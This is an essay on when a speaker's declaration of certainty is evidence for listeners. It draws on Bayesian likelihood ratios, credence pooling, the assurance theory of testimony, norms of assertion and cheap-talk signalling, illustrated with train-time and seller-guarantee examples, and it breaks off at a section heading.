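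One explanation is that a belief stays rational if the person was rational to form it. McGrath rejects this with a case in which you believe that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War. The belief is false, and you have long forgotten that you got it from your six-year-old son. If the explanation were right, you ought to drop this belief and keep your belief about the number of Punic Wars, although you can't now recall anything that distinguishes them. McGrath thinks it is rational to keep both.

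Another explanation is that your evidence is your seeming to remember both facts. McGrath objects that many memory beliefs come with no special feeling of remembering, and that young children hold such beliefs rationally before they can think about their own memories. He concludes that people may simply keep a memory belief until they have a reason to give it up.

Likelihood ratios offer a way to treat a belief as evidence for itself, though McGrath does not do so. A conviction whose grounds are lost is a trace of whatever produced it. Its likelihood ratio is an average over all the grounds that might have produced such a conviction, weighted by how likely each was to produce it. Most of your beliefs about ancient history probably came from books and teachers, so their reliability supports your belief about Hannibal. The belief loses that support once you remember that it came from your son.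 McGrath similarly suggests that the support a person gets from merely believing may shrink as she learns more about her original evidence.

McGrath admits that this view has a counterintuitive result. In his example, a man has several times seen his brother-in-law with an unfamiliar woman. He comes to believe that his brother-in-law is having an affair, then takes a pill that erases his memories of the sightings. On this view, the man's believing it adds support only once he has forgotten the sightings. McGrath replies that the man need not be more rational than he was before, and that he may have lost other things worth having, such as knowledge. The reply is fair, but it shows that this kind of rationality is a weak guide to what the brother-in-law has done. The man may be making sensible use of what he has left, but anyone who knew about the sightings would rely on them instead.

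Abelard Podgorski has a different account of why people may keep such beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that a person doesn't have to reconsider a belief unless she has a special reason to, so she can keep one whose grounds she has forgotten. But if she does reconsider it and reaffirms it, she needs some evidence, for example that her memory is usually reliable. This matters for declarations of certainty because people often make them when someone has just questioned what they believe. If the question makes them reconsider, they need such evidence to reaffirm the belief.

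### When conviction counts against the belief

If the value of a conviction as a trace depends on the believer's record, a bad enough record should make it count against the belief. Egan and Elga (2005) discuss such a person in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, in a passage that Weatherson quotes. They call him AE and say he is one of the two of them. When AE has to make a close call between two roads, he tends to choose the wrong one. He knows this, but he can't fix it by going against his first instinct, because his considered judgments also go wrong, even when he has second-guessed himself.

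Suppose AE's considered judgments at such junctions are right 30 per cent of the time, whichever road is correct. If he judges that he should turn left, the likelihood ratio for "left is correct" is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If he started at even odds, his credence in left should drop to 0.3. He would then be fairly confident that he should turn right, but he knows that his confident judgments in favour of right are usually wrong too. Egan and Elga conclude that he should suspend judgment, since any other opinion would undermine itself, and let someone else navigate whenever he can.

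They also hold that it is never rational to believe oneself an anti-expert, someone whose opinions on a subject tend to be wrong. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, disagrees and describes cases in which real people become more rational by believing this about themselves.

Weatherson thinks AE need not always suspend judgment. Suppose AE first asks nine experts, who have all consulted one another, and they all tell him to turn left. He agrees. His agreement is some evidence that left is wrong, but he still has the experts' advice. If that advice multiplies the odds on left by 20 and his own judgment multiplies them by 0.43, even odds become about 8.6 to 1, a credence of about 0.9. AE would have to ignore the experts and suspend judgment only if his own judgment had replaced their advice as his evidence.

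## The view that declared certainty is evidence for listeners

AE treats his own judgments as readings from an unreliable instrument, and the visitor can treat his colleague's words in the same way. Her saying "I am certain" supports an 11:40 departure if she is more likely to say it when there is an 11:40 train than when there isn't. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, start from the same idea about numerical credences, arguing that another person's credence is evidence and that an ideal listener would update on it by Bayes' rule, as he would on anything else he learned.

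On this view, a speaker's conviction can be evidence for listeners even if it does not justify her own belief. Whether it is evidence depends only on the comparison of frequencies that Locke, Wittgenstein and Sextus did not make.

### What the word "certainly" adds

A speaker who says that a claim is certainly true both asserts the claim and chooses a strong word for it. The two parts can have different evidential weight. Write H for the claim, A for her asserting it and C for her adding "certainly". The likelihood ratio for everything she says is then a product:

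[P(A given H) / P(A given not-H)] × [P(C given H and A) / P(C given not-H and A)]

Suppose a listener starts at even odds, and the speaker is three times as likely to assert the claim if it is true as if it is false. Her assertion raises his odds to 3 to 1, a credence of 0.75. Now suppose she adds "certainly" to 50 per cent of her true assertions and 25 per cent of her false ones. Because the word is twice as likely to accompany a true assertion as a false one, hearing it doubles his odds to 6 to 1, a credence of about 0.86.

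Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 400 assertions like this one, 300 are true and 100 are false. She adds "certainly" to 150 of the true ones and 25 of the false ones, so 150 of the 175 assertions with the word are true. Of the 225 without it, 150 are true, so listeners who know her habits should lower their confidence from 0.75 to 0.67 when she leaves the word out. If calling some of her assertions certain makes them more credible, it also makes the rest less credible.

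Speakers with other habits give different results, even if asserting the claim has a ratio of 3 for all of them:

| "Certainly" in true assertions | "Certainly" in false assertions | Ratio for the word | Credence with the word | Credence without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 2 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 50% | 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

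The speaker in the second row adds the word equally often whether she is right or wrong, so it adds no evidence. The speaker in the third row adds it more often when she is wrong. This could happen if people doubt her mostly when she is wrong, because people often insist that they are certain when somebody has just doubted them. A salesman who profits from being believed may show the same pattern. The speaker in the last row rarely calls anything certain, so her listeners learn a lot when she does and little when she doesn't.

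The listener may remain doubtful even when the likelihood ratio is above 1. If he had started with a credence of 0.01, a total ratio of 6 would have raised it only to about 0.06.

Listeners seldom know a speaker's rates, but experiments suggest that they try to judge them. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney think that confidence sways people because, without other information, they take it as a sign of being right. They asked participants to choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. The choices depended on whether a witness's confidence had matched her accuracy, and neither confidence nor accuracy explained them alone. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) reports two experiments in which an error hurt a witness's credibility more if she had been confident about it. After an error, a less confident witness could even seem more credible than a more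 confident one.

A Bayesian listener could react in the same way. Suppose he thinks a witness is equally likely to be careful or careless with the word "certainly". Both kinds of witness make equally many mistakes and use the word in half of their true statements, but the careful kind uses it in 5 per cent of false statements and the careless kind in 50 per cent. At first, he should think she is about 1.8 times as likely to say "certainly" when her statement is true as when it is false. If she then proves wrong about something she called certain, he should be about 91 per cent confident that she is careless, and the ratio falls to about 1.1, so her next "certainly" is almost no evidence. If she proves wrong about something she did not call certain, she is probably careful, and the ratio rises to about 2.4. Either mistake may also make him trust her less in general.

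These experiments are about what listeners assume, and they leave open how often confident people are right.

### Updating on a report without adopting it

In the first row of the table, the speaker says she is certain and the listener ends up with a credence of 0.86. This is consistent even if he believes she is completely sincere, because she has reported her state of mind and he has considered how often people who report certainty are right. If he adopted her credence instead, and "certain" meant credence 1, he would have to move to 1.

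Richardson's *Learning with Confidence* (2025) separates how much a learner trusts incoming information from how probable he thinks the claim is. In one simple rule from the paper, a learner who hears a claim gives it a degree of trust from 0 to 1 and moves that fraction of the way from his old credence to 1. With a credence of 0.4 and trust of 0.5, he would move to 0.7. If an unreliable gossip tells him something he already believes with credence 0.9, he may give the report almost no trust and still end up above 0.9 because of his prior belief. With full trust, he moves to 1 wherever he started. Richardson points out that this update is irreversible, since the old credence can't be recovered from the new one.

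Adopting another person's credence is sometimes right. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who pool all their information and agree on a credence. One of them then collects more evidence while the other learns nothing. If the first forgets nothing and reports a new credence of 0.8, the second should adopt it, because it is based on everything the second knows and more. The visitor may be close to the second person's position if he knows nothing about trains and his colleague is well calibrated. But if she reports credence 1, he should adopt that number only if he is sure that she is never wrong when she reports it.

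### Multiplicative pooling

Updating properly on a report takes more than most listeners have. Easwaran and colleagues imagine someone meeting a professor from a distant university, about whose credences he could have had no earlier opinion. The calculation is also demanding. If two acquaintances each have credences in two claims, in steps of 0.1, a listener would need opinions about more than 300,000 combinations. They therefore propose a shortcut, multiplicative pooling, which they call upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". If the listener's credence is p and the speaker's is q, the listener's new credence is

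pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

This amounts to multiplying the two people's odds. As far as Easwaran and colleagues know, the formula first appeared in an 1857 article on testimony by the mathematician George Boole.

In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg describe a reader who is 40 per cent confident that a candidate will win an election and then reads a columnist who puts the chance at 80 per cent. The reader's odds are 2 to 3 and the columnist's are 4 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives 8 to 3, a credence of about 73 per cent. Averaging the two credences would give 60 per cent.

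Averaging and multiplicative pooling can move a credence in opposite directions. In a case that Easwaran and colleagues take from Christensen, a doctor is 0.97 confident in a dosage and asks an equally qualified colleague, who has independently reached the same dosage with a confidence of 0.96. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident, even though her colleague agrees with her. Multiplicative pooling would raise her confidence to about 0.998, because the dosage would be wrong only if both doctors had badly misjudged the case.

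Averaging also makes the order of conversations matter. A person with credence 0.3 who averages with someone at 0.5 and then with someone at 0.8 ends at 0.6. If she meets them in the opposite order, she ends at 0.525. Under multiplicative pooling, she reaches about 0.63 either way. Pettigrew and Weisberg consider people who also adjust their related beliefs after each conversation. They prove that, among rules that meet four conditions, only multiplicative pooling guarantees that the order makes no difference. One condition is that swapping the two people's credences changes nothing, so the proof is about people who are equally competent and well informed.

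Multiplicative pooling gives the same answer as Bayes' rule when the likelihood ratio of a report of q is q/(1 − q). Easwaran and colleagues illustrate this with a speaker who rounds his credence to the nearest tenth. The listener thinks the speaker will report 0.8 with probability 8/55 if the claim is true and 2/55 if it is false, a ratio of 4. The two probabilities are equal for a report of 0.5, so that report does not change the listener's credence. For a report of 1, the probabilities are 10/55 and zero.

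If the speaker declares certainty, q is 1 and the formula reduces to p/p, which is 1 for any p above zero and undefined if p is 0. A listener who gave the claim a credence of 0.01 and one who gave it 0.9 would both have to become certain, and under Bayes' rule no later evidence could then change their minds. This result follows from assuming that the speaker never reports credence 1 in a false claim. St Paul's confidence in persecuting the Christians shows that people in general do not meet that standard.

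A listener can avoid the problem by converting the speaker's words into a credence before he pools. When the speaker in the first row of the table says "certainly", her total ratio is 6, and odds of 6 to 1 correspond to a credence of about 0.86. The listener should therefore put 0.86 into the formula, even if she sincerely describes her own credence as 1.

### When pooling goes wrong

Reports of credences below 1 can mislead too. Easwaran and colleagues imagine three friends in Southern California planning a trip to the beach on Saturday. All of them know that it is sunny there 80 per cent of the time, and none has seen a forecast. Each reports a credence of 0.8, and the simple formula combines these into about 0.98, although nobody has learned anything about Saturday's weather. The remedy is to compare each report with what the speaker would have believed anyway. Here a report of 0.8 should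 count as no evidence, so the credence stays at 0.8. The same adjustment works for a sports fan who always overrates his team. For someone like AE, who tends to be wrong when confident, Easwaran and colleagues swap q and 1 − q in the formula.

The subject of the speaker's report also matters. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, consider two friends with a coin of unknown bias. Both start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each then tosses the coin 20 times in private. One gets 5 heads and the other gets 15. If they exchange their full credences about the bias and multiply them, each ends up with the same credences as if they had seen 20 heads in 40 tosses. Each gains the other's evidence without either describing it. This works because the tosses are independent once the bias is fixed and because neither friend favoured any bias at the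 start. If the speaker did favour some biases, a listener who knows the speaker's starting credences can divide them out.

The formula fails if the friends report only how confident they are that the next toss will be heads. Suppose each had seen 15 heads in 20 separate tosses. Each should then have a credence of about 0.73 in heads, and someone who saw all 40 tosses should have about 0.74, but the formula would give 0.88. The friends' agreement is good evidence that the coin lands heads about three times in four, but not that it lands heads more often than that.

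### When the listener has examined the grounds

The man who went to the platform and read the timetable has less use for the colleague's declaration than the visitor does. Suppose timetables at this station are right 98 per cent of the time, and that her certainty comes entirely from having read this one. If the timetable is wrong, perhaps because the company has changed the schedule, she doesn't know it. She would therefore declare herself certain just as readily whether the timetable was right or wrong. For someone who already knows what it shows, her declaration has a likelihood ratio of 1. In symbols, with G for the grounds and D for the declaration:

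P(H given G and D) = P(H given G)

When this equation holds, the grounds screen off the declaration. Her declaration was useful to the visitor because it suggested that she had grounds, but the man on the platform can see the grounds himself. If he had heard her first, he would still have had good reason to read the timetable, because doing so would have raised his credence from 0.86 to 0.98. Once he has read it, hearing her leaves his credence at 0.98. This is true even if the speaker is an expert, as long as the listener has all of her grounds and can assess them as well as she can.

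Few listeners fully meet those conditions. The colleague may have heard an announcement that the man on the platform missed, or may know that this timetable replaced an unreliable one. Even if she tells him everything she can, two kinds of doubt may remain.

Some grounds for belief cannot be put into words. A nurse, for example, may be sure that a patient is getting worse before she can say why. Easwaran and colleagues discuss chicken-sexers, who according to philosophical lore (which they note is not entirely accurate) learn to tell male chicks from female ones without being able to explain how. Suppose two chicken-sexers look at the same chick, and one has a credence of 0.7 that it is male while the other has 0.9. They may be responding to different features of the chick. A farmer beside them sees it too, but he hasn't examined their grounds in any useful sense, so their confidence is still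 evidence for him.

*Pooling, Products, and Priors*, an earlier draft of Pettigrew and Weisberg's 2024 paper, suggests treating such skill as equivalent to extra information that the speaker may hold only tacitly. For example, someone who has handled many similar coins might approach a new one as if she had already seen it land heads five times in ten tosses. Her opinion can give a listener the benefit of that experience even when both have seen the same tosses of the new coin.

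The other doubt is whether the listener has read the grounds correctly. In an example of Christensen's, five people split a restaurant bill evenly and add a 20 per cent tip. One of them works out in his head that each owes $43, while a friend gets $45. Both can see the total, so they have the same evidence, and it settles the answer. But each can make a mistake whether or not the other does. Easwaran and colleagues conclude that the friend's answer should count as much as if she had worked from separate evidence. If she had also said $43, he would have had good reason to become more confident, even though he already had every figure she used.

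Agreement counts for less when the shared evidence is inconclusive. Easwaran and colleagues describe two meteorologists studying the same data. Each believes the data support rain either to degree 0.6 or to degree 0.4, and is 75 per cent confident that it is 0.6. Each therefore has a credence of 0.55 in rain. When they discover they agree, each should become 90 per cent confident that the data support rain to degree 0.6, which raises the credence in rain only to 0.58. If more forecasters read the same data in the same way, the credence would approach 0.6 but never pass it.

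So how much her declaration helps the man on the platform depends on what he is unsure about. Suppose he has forgotten his glasses and is only 0.9 confident that he read the time correctly, but is sure that the timetable is right. If her reading was independent of his, her declaration keeps its ratio of 6 and raises his odds from 9:1 to 54:1, a credence of about 0.98. If he is sure that he read the time correctly and fears only that the timetable is out of date, her declaration doesn't help him, because she relied on the same timetable.

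### Several speakers with one source

Suppose ten colleagues tell the visitor they are certain the train leaves at 11:40. If each declaration had a likelihood ratio of 6 and he multiplied them all, even odds would become more than 60 million to 1. But suppose nine of them heard the time from the tenth and repeat what she says in the same tone. They will repeat it whether she is right or wrong, so given her declaration, each of theirs has a likelihood ratio of 1. All ten together multiply his odds by 6, the same as hers alone would.

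This problem can arise even if the colleagues did not copy one another. If all ten looked up the time separately on the same website, hearing from several of them helps the visitor a little, since one person might have misread the page. But they can only convince him that the website gives 11:40, and once he is sure of that, their declarations give him no further evidence about the time. If the website is right 95 per cent of the time, his credence should not go above 0.95 however many of its users he asks.

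Conversation can create the same dependence among people who began with separate evidence. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, one person has a credence of 0.8 and two others have 0.6 each. If she pools with both before the other two have talked, her credence rises to 0.9. If the other two pool with each other first, their credences both rise to about 0.69, and each already includes the other's evidence. Pooling with both would then take her to about 0.95, because she would count the evidence of each of the other two twice.

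The two could also mislead themselves. If they kept comparing credences and multiplying, they would go from 0.6 to 0.69, then to about 0.84, and then to about 0.96, with no new evidence after the first exchange. They would be repeating the mistake of the man who lay in bed wondering about his back door, but each would now have a companion who seemed to confirm the belief. A listener who met them at this stage would have less reason to be persuaded than their confidence suggested.

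Easwaran and colleagues correct for dependence by raising each person's odds to a power. In the example with three people, using a power of 1/2 for each of the two who had already compared notes brings the answer back to 0.9. A listener who thinks five partly dependent opinions are worth three independent ones can give each a power of 3/5. For the ten colleagues with one informant, the power would be 1/10. The formula does not supply these powers, so the listener has to find out where the speakers got their beliefs. Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether any simple rule could handle dependence in general.

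## The view that declaring certainty adds a commitment

Some philosophers think that a speaker who makes a claim gives evidence and also takes responsibility for the claim, much as a person who makes a promise takes responsibility for keeping it. If a visitor misses his train because his colleague was wrong about the time, he may feel that she let him down, especially if she told him she was certain. He would not feel let down by a wet pavement that made him think it had rained when the water came from a garden hose. A likelihood ratio leaves out this difference because it treats both the colleague's words and the wet pavement only as signs.

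### Giving one's word

In *Other Minds*, Austin (1946), an Oxford philosopher of language, compared saying "I know" with saying "I promise". Someone who says "I shall be there" announces an intention. If she says "I promise", she binds herself to other people and stakes her reputation on turning up. Austin thought "I know" differs from "I am sure" in the same way. A speaker who says "I know" gives others her word rather than reporting a stronger state of mind, since no degree of confidence ranks above being quite sure. Others may then rely on the claim, and even say that they know it too, at second hand. If she said it carelessly, she may be responsible for the trouble they get into.

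The comparison explains why "I know it is so, but I may be wrong" sounds as bad as "I promise I will, but I may fail". Everyone is liable to error, but Austin thought a speaker may ignore that general risk when she says "I know". She should avoid the words only if she has a concrete reason to think she may be mistaken in this case. For example, the colleague should not say she knows the train time if she has heard that the railway changed its schedule last week.

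Austin's comparison gives this view much less support when the speaker says "I am certain". He contrasted "I am sure", and even "I'm absolutely sure", with "I know". A person who says she is sure speaks for herself, and the listener is free to accept or reject her claim. If he accepts it because he thinks she is careful, that is his responsibility. On this account, the colleague commits herself to more by saying "I know it's 11:40" than by saying "I'm absolutely sure it's 11:40".

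That distinction seems too sharp for ordinary speech. If the visitor says that his job depends on catching the train and asks a colleague whether she is certain of the time, she can hardly answer "I'm certain" and say later that she was only describing her state of mind. He asked her to vouch for the time, and she did. But someone who mutters "I'm certain I left my keys here" has not vouched for anything to anyone, so the words do not always have this effect.

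Critics have also attacked the comparison because saying "I promise" creates a promise, but saying "I know" does not create knowledge. A person who breaks a promise still made it, whereas a person who says "I know" and turns out to be wrong never knew. Vaccarino Bremner (2020), in *‘When you (say you) know, you can’t be wrong’*, describes nearly sixty years of derision on this point, including one critic's remark that ten minutes' reflection would have exposed the mistake.

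Austin foresaw the objection and thought the contrast "more apparent than real". In both cases the complaint is that the speaker said the words and then things turned out badly. He also pointed out that "I swear" is used about facts but works like "I promise", since a person who swears to something false has still sworn to it.

Vaccarino Bremner defends him by distinguishing between knowing something and telling someone that you know it. In her example, Hugo is looking sadly at his black coffee, and Odile tells him there is milk in the refrigerator. He asks whether she is sure, and she says she knows there is. Her first remark had already told him about the milk, so the second adds her authority. Hugo then finds only a puddle of milk, because he drank the rest the night before and forgot. Odile did not know there was milk, but she did vouch for it, and she was justified in vouching for it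 because she had bought a pint the previous day.

This seems a good answer to the critics. But it also shows that a commitment can be real, sincere and reasonable even when the claim is false, so it doesn't explain why Hugo should take Odile's commitment as a reason to believe her.

### Whether a guarantee is a reason to believe

On the assurance view of testimony, a speaker who tells someone something gives him a reason to believe it that is not evidence. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that she gives this reason by openly taking responsibility for the truth of her statement. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes telling as an invitation. A listener who accepts it is entitled to believe the claim just from understanding what the speaker is doing, without first establishing that she is usually right.

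Hinchman supports this with a case in which a man plainly needs to know the time and a woman tells him it is noon. If he does not count this as any reason to think it is noon, he slights her. He need not slight her if he only overhears her telling someone else and ignores it, and he does not slight her if he doubts her watch because he saw her bang it against a lamp-post. Hinchman concludes that she offered the man something she did not offer an eavesdropper, and that she took on a duty to him. If somebody challenges him about the time, he can ask her for a reason, and if she has none, he can complain that she misled him.

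The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objected that a guarantee from an unreliable speaker gives no reason to believe. For example, a man at a station who reads departure times in tea leaves might give a visitor his solemn word that a train leaves at 11:40 and accept full responsibility if it does not. The visitor could then blame him for a mistake, but his guarantee would not make an 11:40 train any more likely. A defender could reply that only a reliable speaker's guarantee counts, but a reliable speaker's words are already evidence in the ordinary way, so the guarantee would add nothing.

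Hinchman's entitlement holds only when there are no contrary reasons, so a visitor who has seen the tea leaves would lose it. But a visitor who has not seen them would keep it, and would be entitled to a belief no better than a guess. The eavesdropper raises a similar difficulty. A woman at the next desk who overhears the colleague tell the visitor "11:40" cannot complain if the time is wrong. But she has heard the same words from the same speaker, and knows that the speaker expected someone to rely on them, so she should be exactly as confident about the train as the visitor is.

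Other critics accept part of the view. Putriningrum, in *The Importance of Sincerity*, argues that a speaker's assurance is weak by itself, even if it is the listener's reason for believing her. *Understanding that We're Getting Told*, a response to Moran, keeps his claim that telling is not giving evidence, but allows listeners to use evidence about the speaker when they interpret what she tells them and decide how to respond. This amendment fits the visitor, who would naturally consider what he knows about his colleague before taking her word, but it makes the strength of his belief depend on that evidence. The guarantee itself then determines who is responsible for a mistake, and perhaps who should cover its cost.

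### What "certainly" adds to a plain statement

A plain statement already commits the speaker to something. If the colleague says only "11:40" and is wrong, the visitor can still complain. Whether adding "certainly" commits her to more depends on how much the plain statement already committed her to.

Stanley (2008) argues in *Knowledge and Certainty* that people should assert only what they are certain of. He points out that "Dogs bark, but I'm not certain that they do" sounds as odd as "Dogs bark, but I don't believe that they do". People also challenge assertions by asking "Are you sure?", which makes sense if speakers ought to be sure of what they assert. He proposes two rules, one requiring psychological certainty and the other epistemic certainty. If he is right, the colleague who says "11:40" has already presented herself as convinced and as having excellent grounds, so adding "I am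 certain" would only repeat this.

These rules might seem to forbid most conversation, since few people have excellent grounds for most of what they say. Stanley thinks the standard for being certain varies with context, so an ordinary memory may be enough for an ordinary question. In *Certainty and Assertion*, Vollet (2022) defends a similar view, that assertion requires epistemic certainty, against the charge that this is too strong for the way people actually talk. If the standard does vary, saying "certainly" could still add a commitment, because the speaker may be accepting a stricter standard than the conversation had required.

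Mandelkern and Dorst argue in *Assertion is Weak* (2022) that people may assert things they are far from certain of. In one of their examples, Liam expects a friend to bring takeaway for dinner. His credence that it will be Indian is 0.55, and he divides the rest among three other cuisines. If asked what the friend will bring, he can properly say "He'll bring Indian". In another example, Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 colleagues have one each. Mandelkern and Dorst think it is fine to answer "It'll be Claire" when asked who will win, although the credence that she will win is only 0.25.

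They also use the question "Are you sure?" against Stanley. Both "Are you sure?" and "Do you know that?" are natural replies to Liam, but "Do you think that?" sounds strange. They argue that asking Liam whether he believes what he said is pointless because he has already presented himself as believing it, while asking whether he is sure is worthwhile because he has not yet said so. Similarly, someone who heard his answer could report that Liam thinks the food will be Indian, but not that he is certain of it.

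Mandelkern and Dorst still have to explain why people cannot say "He'll bring Indian, but I'm not certain he will". They reply that the oddity remains even where a weak assertion is plainly allowed. A game show contestant admits that she does not know when the Seven Years' War began, and the host tells her to guess. She may answer "The war started in 1760", but not "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did". Since the game allows her to guess, the oddity cannot come from a ban on asserting what one does not know.

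Dinges (2024), in *Assertion and Certainty*, explains why it is odd to assert something and then add that one is not certain of it by treating assertion as a kind of shared pretence. A speaker who asserts something proposes that everyone in the conversation act as if they were absolutely certain of it. She need not be certain herself, but saying that she isn't undermines her proposal. On this account, a speaker who sincerely says "I am certain" could be telling listeners that she would act this way without pretence.

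The examples of weak assertion are most convincing when everyone knows the speaker is guessing. The visitor assumes that a person could know the time of a train, and he could fairly complain if "11:40" had rested on a credence of 0.55. Mandelkern and Dorst can accept this, because they think the standard for assertion also changes with context and is high for a witness under oath. So both sides allow that a plain statement commits a speaker to more on some occasions than on others. Declaring certainty can make clear which standard the speaker accepts.

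How much a speaker commits to also depends on the wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* treats "I am pretty (very) sure that p" as a guarded statement rather than a flat assertion of p. So the colleague vouches for less by saying "I'm very sure it's 11:40" than by saying "It certainly leaves at 11:40", and the detective would have committed to less with "I'm certain" than with "It's certain".

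A stronger commitment also changes what the listener is supposed to do. Beddor argues in *Certainty in Action* that people may take a claim for granted in deciding how to act only if it is epistemically certain for them. He notes that it is natural to criticise a careless doctor for using a needle when it was not certain that it was sterilised. A nurse who says that the needle is certainly sterile is telling the doctor that she need not check. If the nurse is wrong, she is partly to blame for the doctor's failure to check.

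### When words cost nothing

Beddor also discusses a case from Baron Reed that connects commitment with evidence. A man who knows Roman history well takes part in a study. He gets a jellybean for each right answer, a painful shock for each wrong one, and nothing if he stays silent. The first question is whether Caesar was born in 100 BC. The man knows that Caesar was, but he is not absolutely sure, so it seems sensible for him to stay silent. If he answers anyway, the researcher learns that he is confident enough to risk a shock for a jellybean. Without the shock, he would have nothing to lose by answering, and the researcher would learn much less.

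Most declarations of certainty are like the version without the shock. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that people can send without losing anything and that nobody can check at the time. Such messages can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want the same thing. The colleague gains nothing if the visitor misses his train, so she has no motive to claim more certainty than she has. A salesman on commission wants the customer to buy the part whether or not it fits. If saying "I'm certain it will fit" helps to sell it, he will say it in both cases, so a customer who understands this should give the words a likelihood ratio of 1.

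Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed the cases in between in 1982. They mainly found that costless messages become less informative as the interests of the speaker and the listener move apart. For example, a mechanic might know how much work a car needs, anywhere from £0 to £1,000, with every amount equally likely. The owner wants to spend exactly that amount, but the mechanic wants him to spend £100 more. If the owner believed every figure, the mechanic would add £100 to each, and the owner would soon stop believing them.

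A vaguer message can survive. The mechanic says either "a small job" or "a big job", and uses the first for anything below some amount *a*. The owner responds to each message by spending the middle of its range, which is *a*/2 for a small job and (1,000 + *a*)/2 for a big one. For the mechanic to have no reason to lie, he must be indifferent between the two messages when the car needs exactly *a*. His preferred spending is then *a* + 100, which must lie halfway between the owner's two responses:

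a + 100 = ½ [a/2 + (1,000 + a)/2] = 250 + a/2

This gives *a* = 300. The owner spends £150 when he hears "a small job" and £650 when he hears "a big job". With these interests, no system of costless messages can give him more precise information. If the mechanic says that the car certainly needs £480 of work, the owner can conclude only that it needs more than £300. If the mechanic wanted him to overspend by £250 or more, *a* would fall to zero, and nothing the mechanic said about the car would be informative.

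### What the speaker stands to lose

A claim can be informative even when the speaker's and listener's interests conflict, if making it can leave the speaker worse off. Austin noted that a person who guarantees something commits to doing something fairly definite if things go wrong. When the commitment is to pay money, a listener can work out what to infer from the guarantee.

Consider a seller who gains B by declaring that a system is certainly safe. If the system fails, the declaration costs her an extra L, perhaps because a contract requires her to pay compensation or a regulator fines her for a false claim. Write p for her credence that the system will fail. If she cares only about her average profit, she makes the claim when

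B − pL > 0, or p < B/L

If B is $1 million and L is $10 million, she will say "certainly safe" whenever she puts the chance of failure below 10 per cent, so her willingness to say it shows only that her estimate is below that figure. For the claim to show that she puts the chance below 1 in 10,000, L would have to be $10 billion.

The claim therefore helps a buyer distinguish between sellers on opposite sides of the threshold, but not between sellers on the same side. For example, there might be three equally common kinds of seller, whose systems fail with probabilities of 20 per cent, 5 per cent and 1 in 20,000. Each seller knows her own figure. Before anyone speaks, the buyer should put the chance of failure at about 8 per cent. If the threshold is 10 per cent, the first kind stays silent and the other two both say "certainly safe". Hearing this lowers the buyer's estimate to about 2.5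 per cent. The best seller cannot distinguish herself from the second unless she accepts a larger loss.

The buyer can learn even less from the claim in some cases. If the gain is larger than the loss, the seller will make the claim even when she expects the system to fail. If people trace only one failure in four back to her, a loss of $10 million costs her an average of $2.5 million per failure, and the threshold rises from 10 to 40 per cent. Also, p is only her own estimate. A seller who sincerely but wrongly thinks that failure is almost impossible will accept any penalty, so the buyer also needs to know how accurate such estimates tend to be.

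L cannot exceed a company's total assets. Suppose those assets, including the $1 million gained from the claim, total $50 million. The company can sign a contract that promises $10 billion if the system fails, but it can lose only $50 million. It will therefore make the claim whenever it puts the chance of failure below 1/50, just as it would if the contract promised $50 million. Promising more than that makes the guarantee sound stronger but no more informative.

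The ceiling can be even lower for the most serious failures, because L counts only what the declaration adds to the company's losses. If a failure would kill people, their families' claims might take the whole $50 million whatever the company had said. Declaring the system certainly safe would then add nothing to the company's losses, and the company would gain from the declaration however likely it thought failure was. The buyer might still learn something from the company's decision to sell the system at all, since selling it is what puts the $50 million at risk.

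An insurer with more money can show confidence in a lower chance of failure. If it agrees to pay out $10 billion for a premium of $1 million, it loses money on average unless the chance of failure is below 1 in 10,000. If it has the $10 billion, its willingness to sell the policy is evidence that it puts the chance below that figure. The buyer then relies on the insurer's estimate, and the insurer gains nothing by overstating the system's reliability.

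### Whether listeners make speakers pay

The colleague has signed no contract with the visitor, so she mainly risks losing his trust. This risk can work like L, but only if listeners hold a mistake against a speaker more when she was confident than when she was hesitant. In the witness experiments by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, an error damaged a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant witness's.

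Confident speakers lose credibility for an error only if listeners find out about it. Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun reported two studies in 2013 that varied how easily people could learn an adviser's record. When participants could see how accurate the advisers had been, they gave low credibility ratings to those who had been confident and wrong. When feedback was missing or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying the record of an adviser who sounded more confident, so confidence discouraged the checking that would have hurt the credibility of advisers who were confident and wrong.

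Vullioud and colleagues argued in 2017 that expressing confidence works as a commitment, because the speaker accepts a loss of reputation if the message proves unreliable. They therefore predicted that a speaker who turns out to be wrong would lose less if listeners believed her for some other reason, such as the plausibility of what she said, than if they relied on her confidence. If people only disliked overconfidence as a trait, their reasons for believing her should make no difference.

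How much a speaker risks by sounding certain also depends on how long she will need her reputation. Suppose a consultant expects 20 more jobs from a client, each worth £500 in profit. By declaring herself certain, she can win an extra £1,000 now, but the client will drop her if he discovers that she was wrong, and she will lose £10,000. If he discovers every error, she will declare certainty when she puts her chance of being wrong below 10 per cent. If he discovers only one error in five, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. On her last job before retirement, she has no future work to lose, so she again risks nothing by declaring certainty.

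## How often people are right when they say they are certain

A speaker who would lose a lot by being wrong usually calls a claim certain only if she is sure of it. Her sincerity helps a listener only if people who are sure are right more often than people who are not. Psychologists have made that comparison for quiz questions, medical diagnoses, weather forecasts and police lineups, and the results vary widely by task.

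### Answers that people called certain

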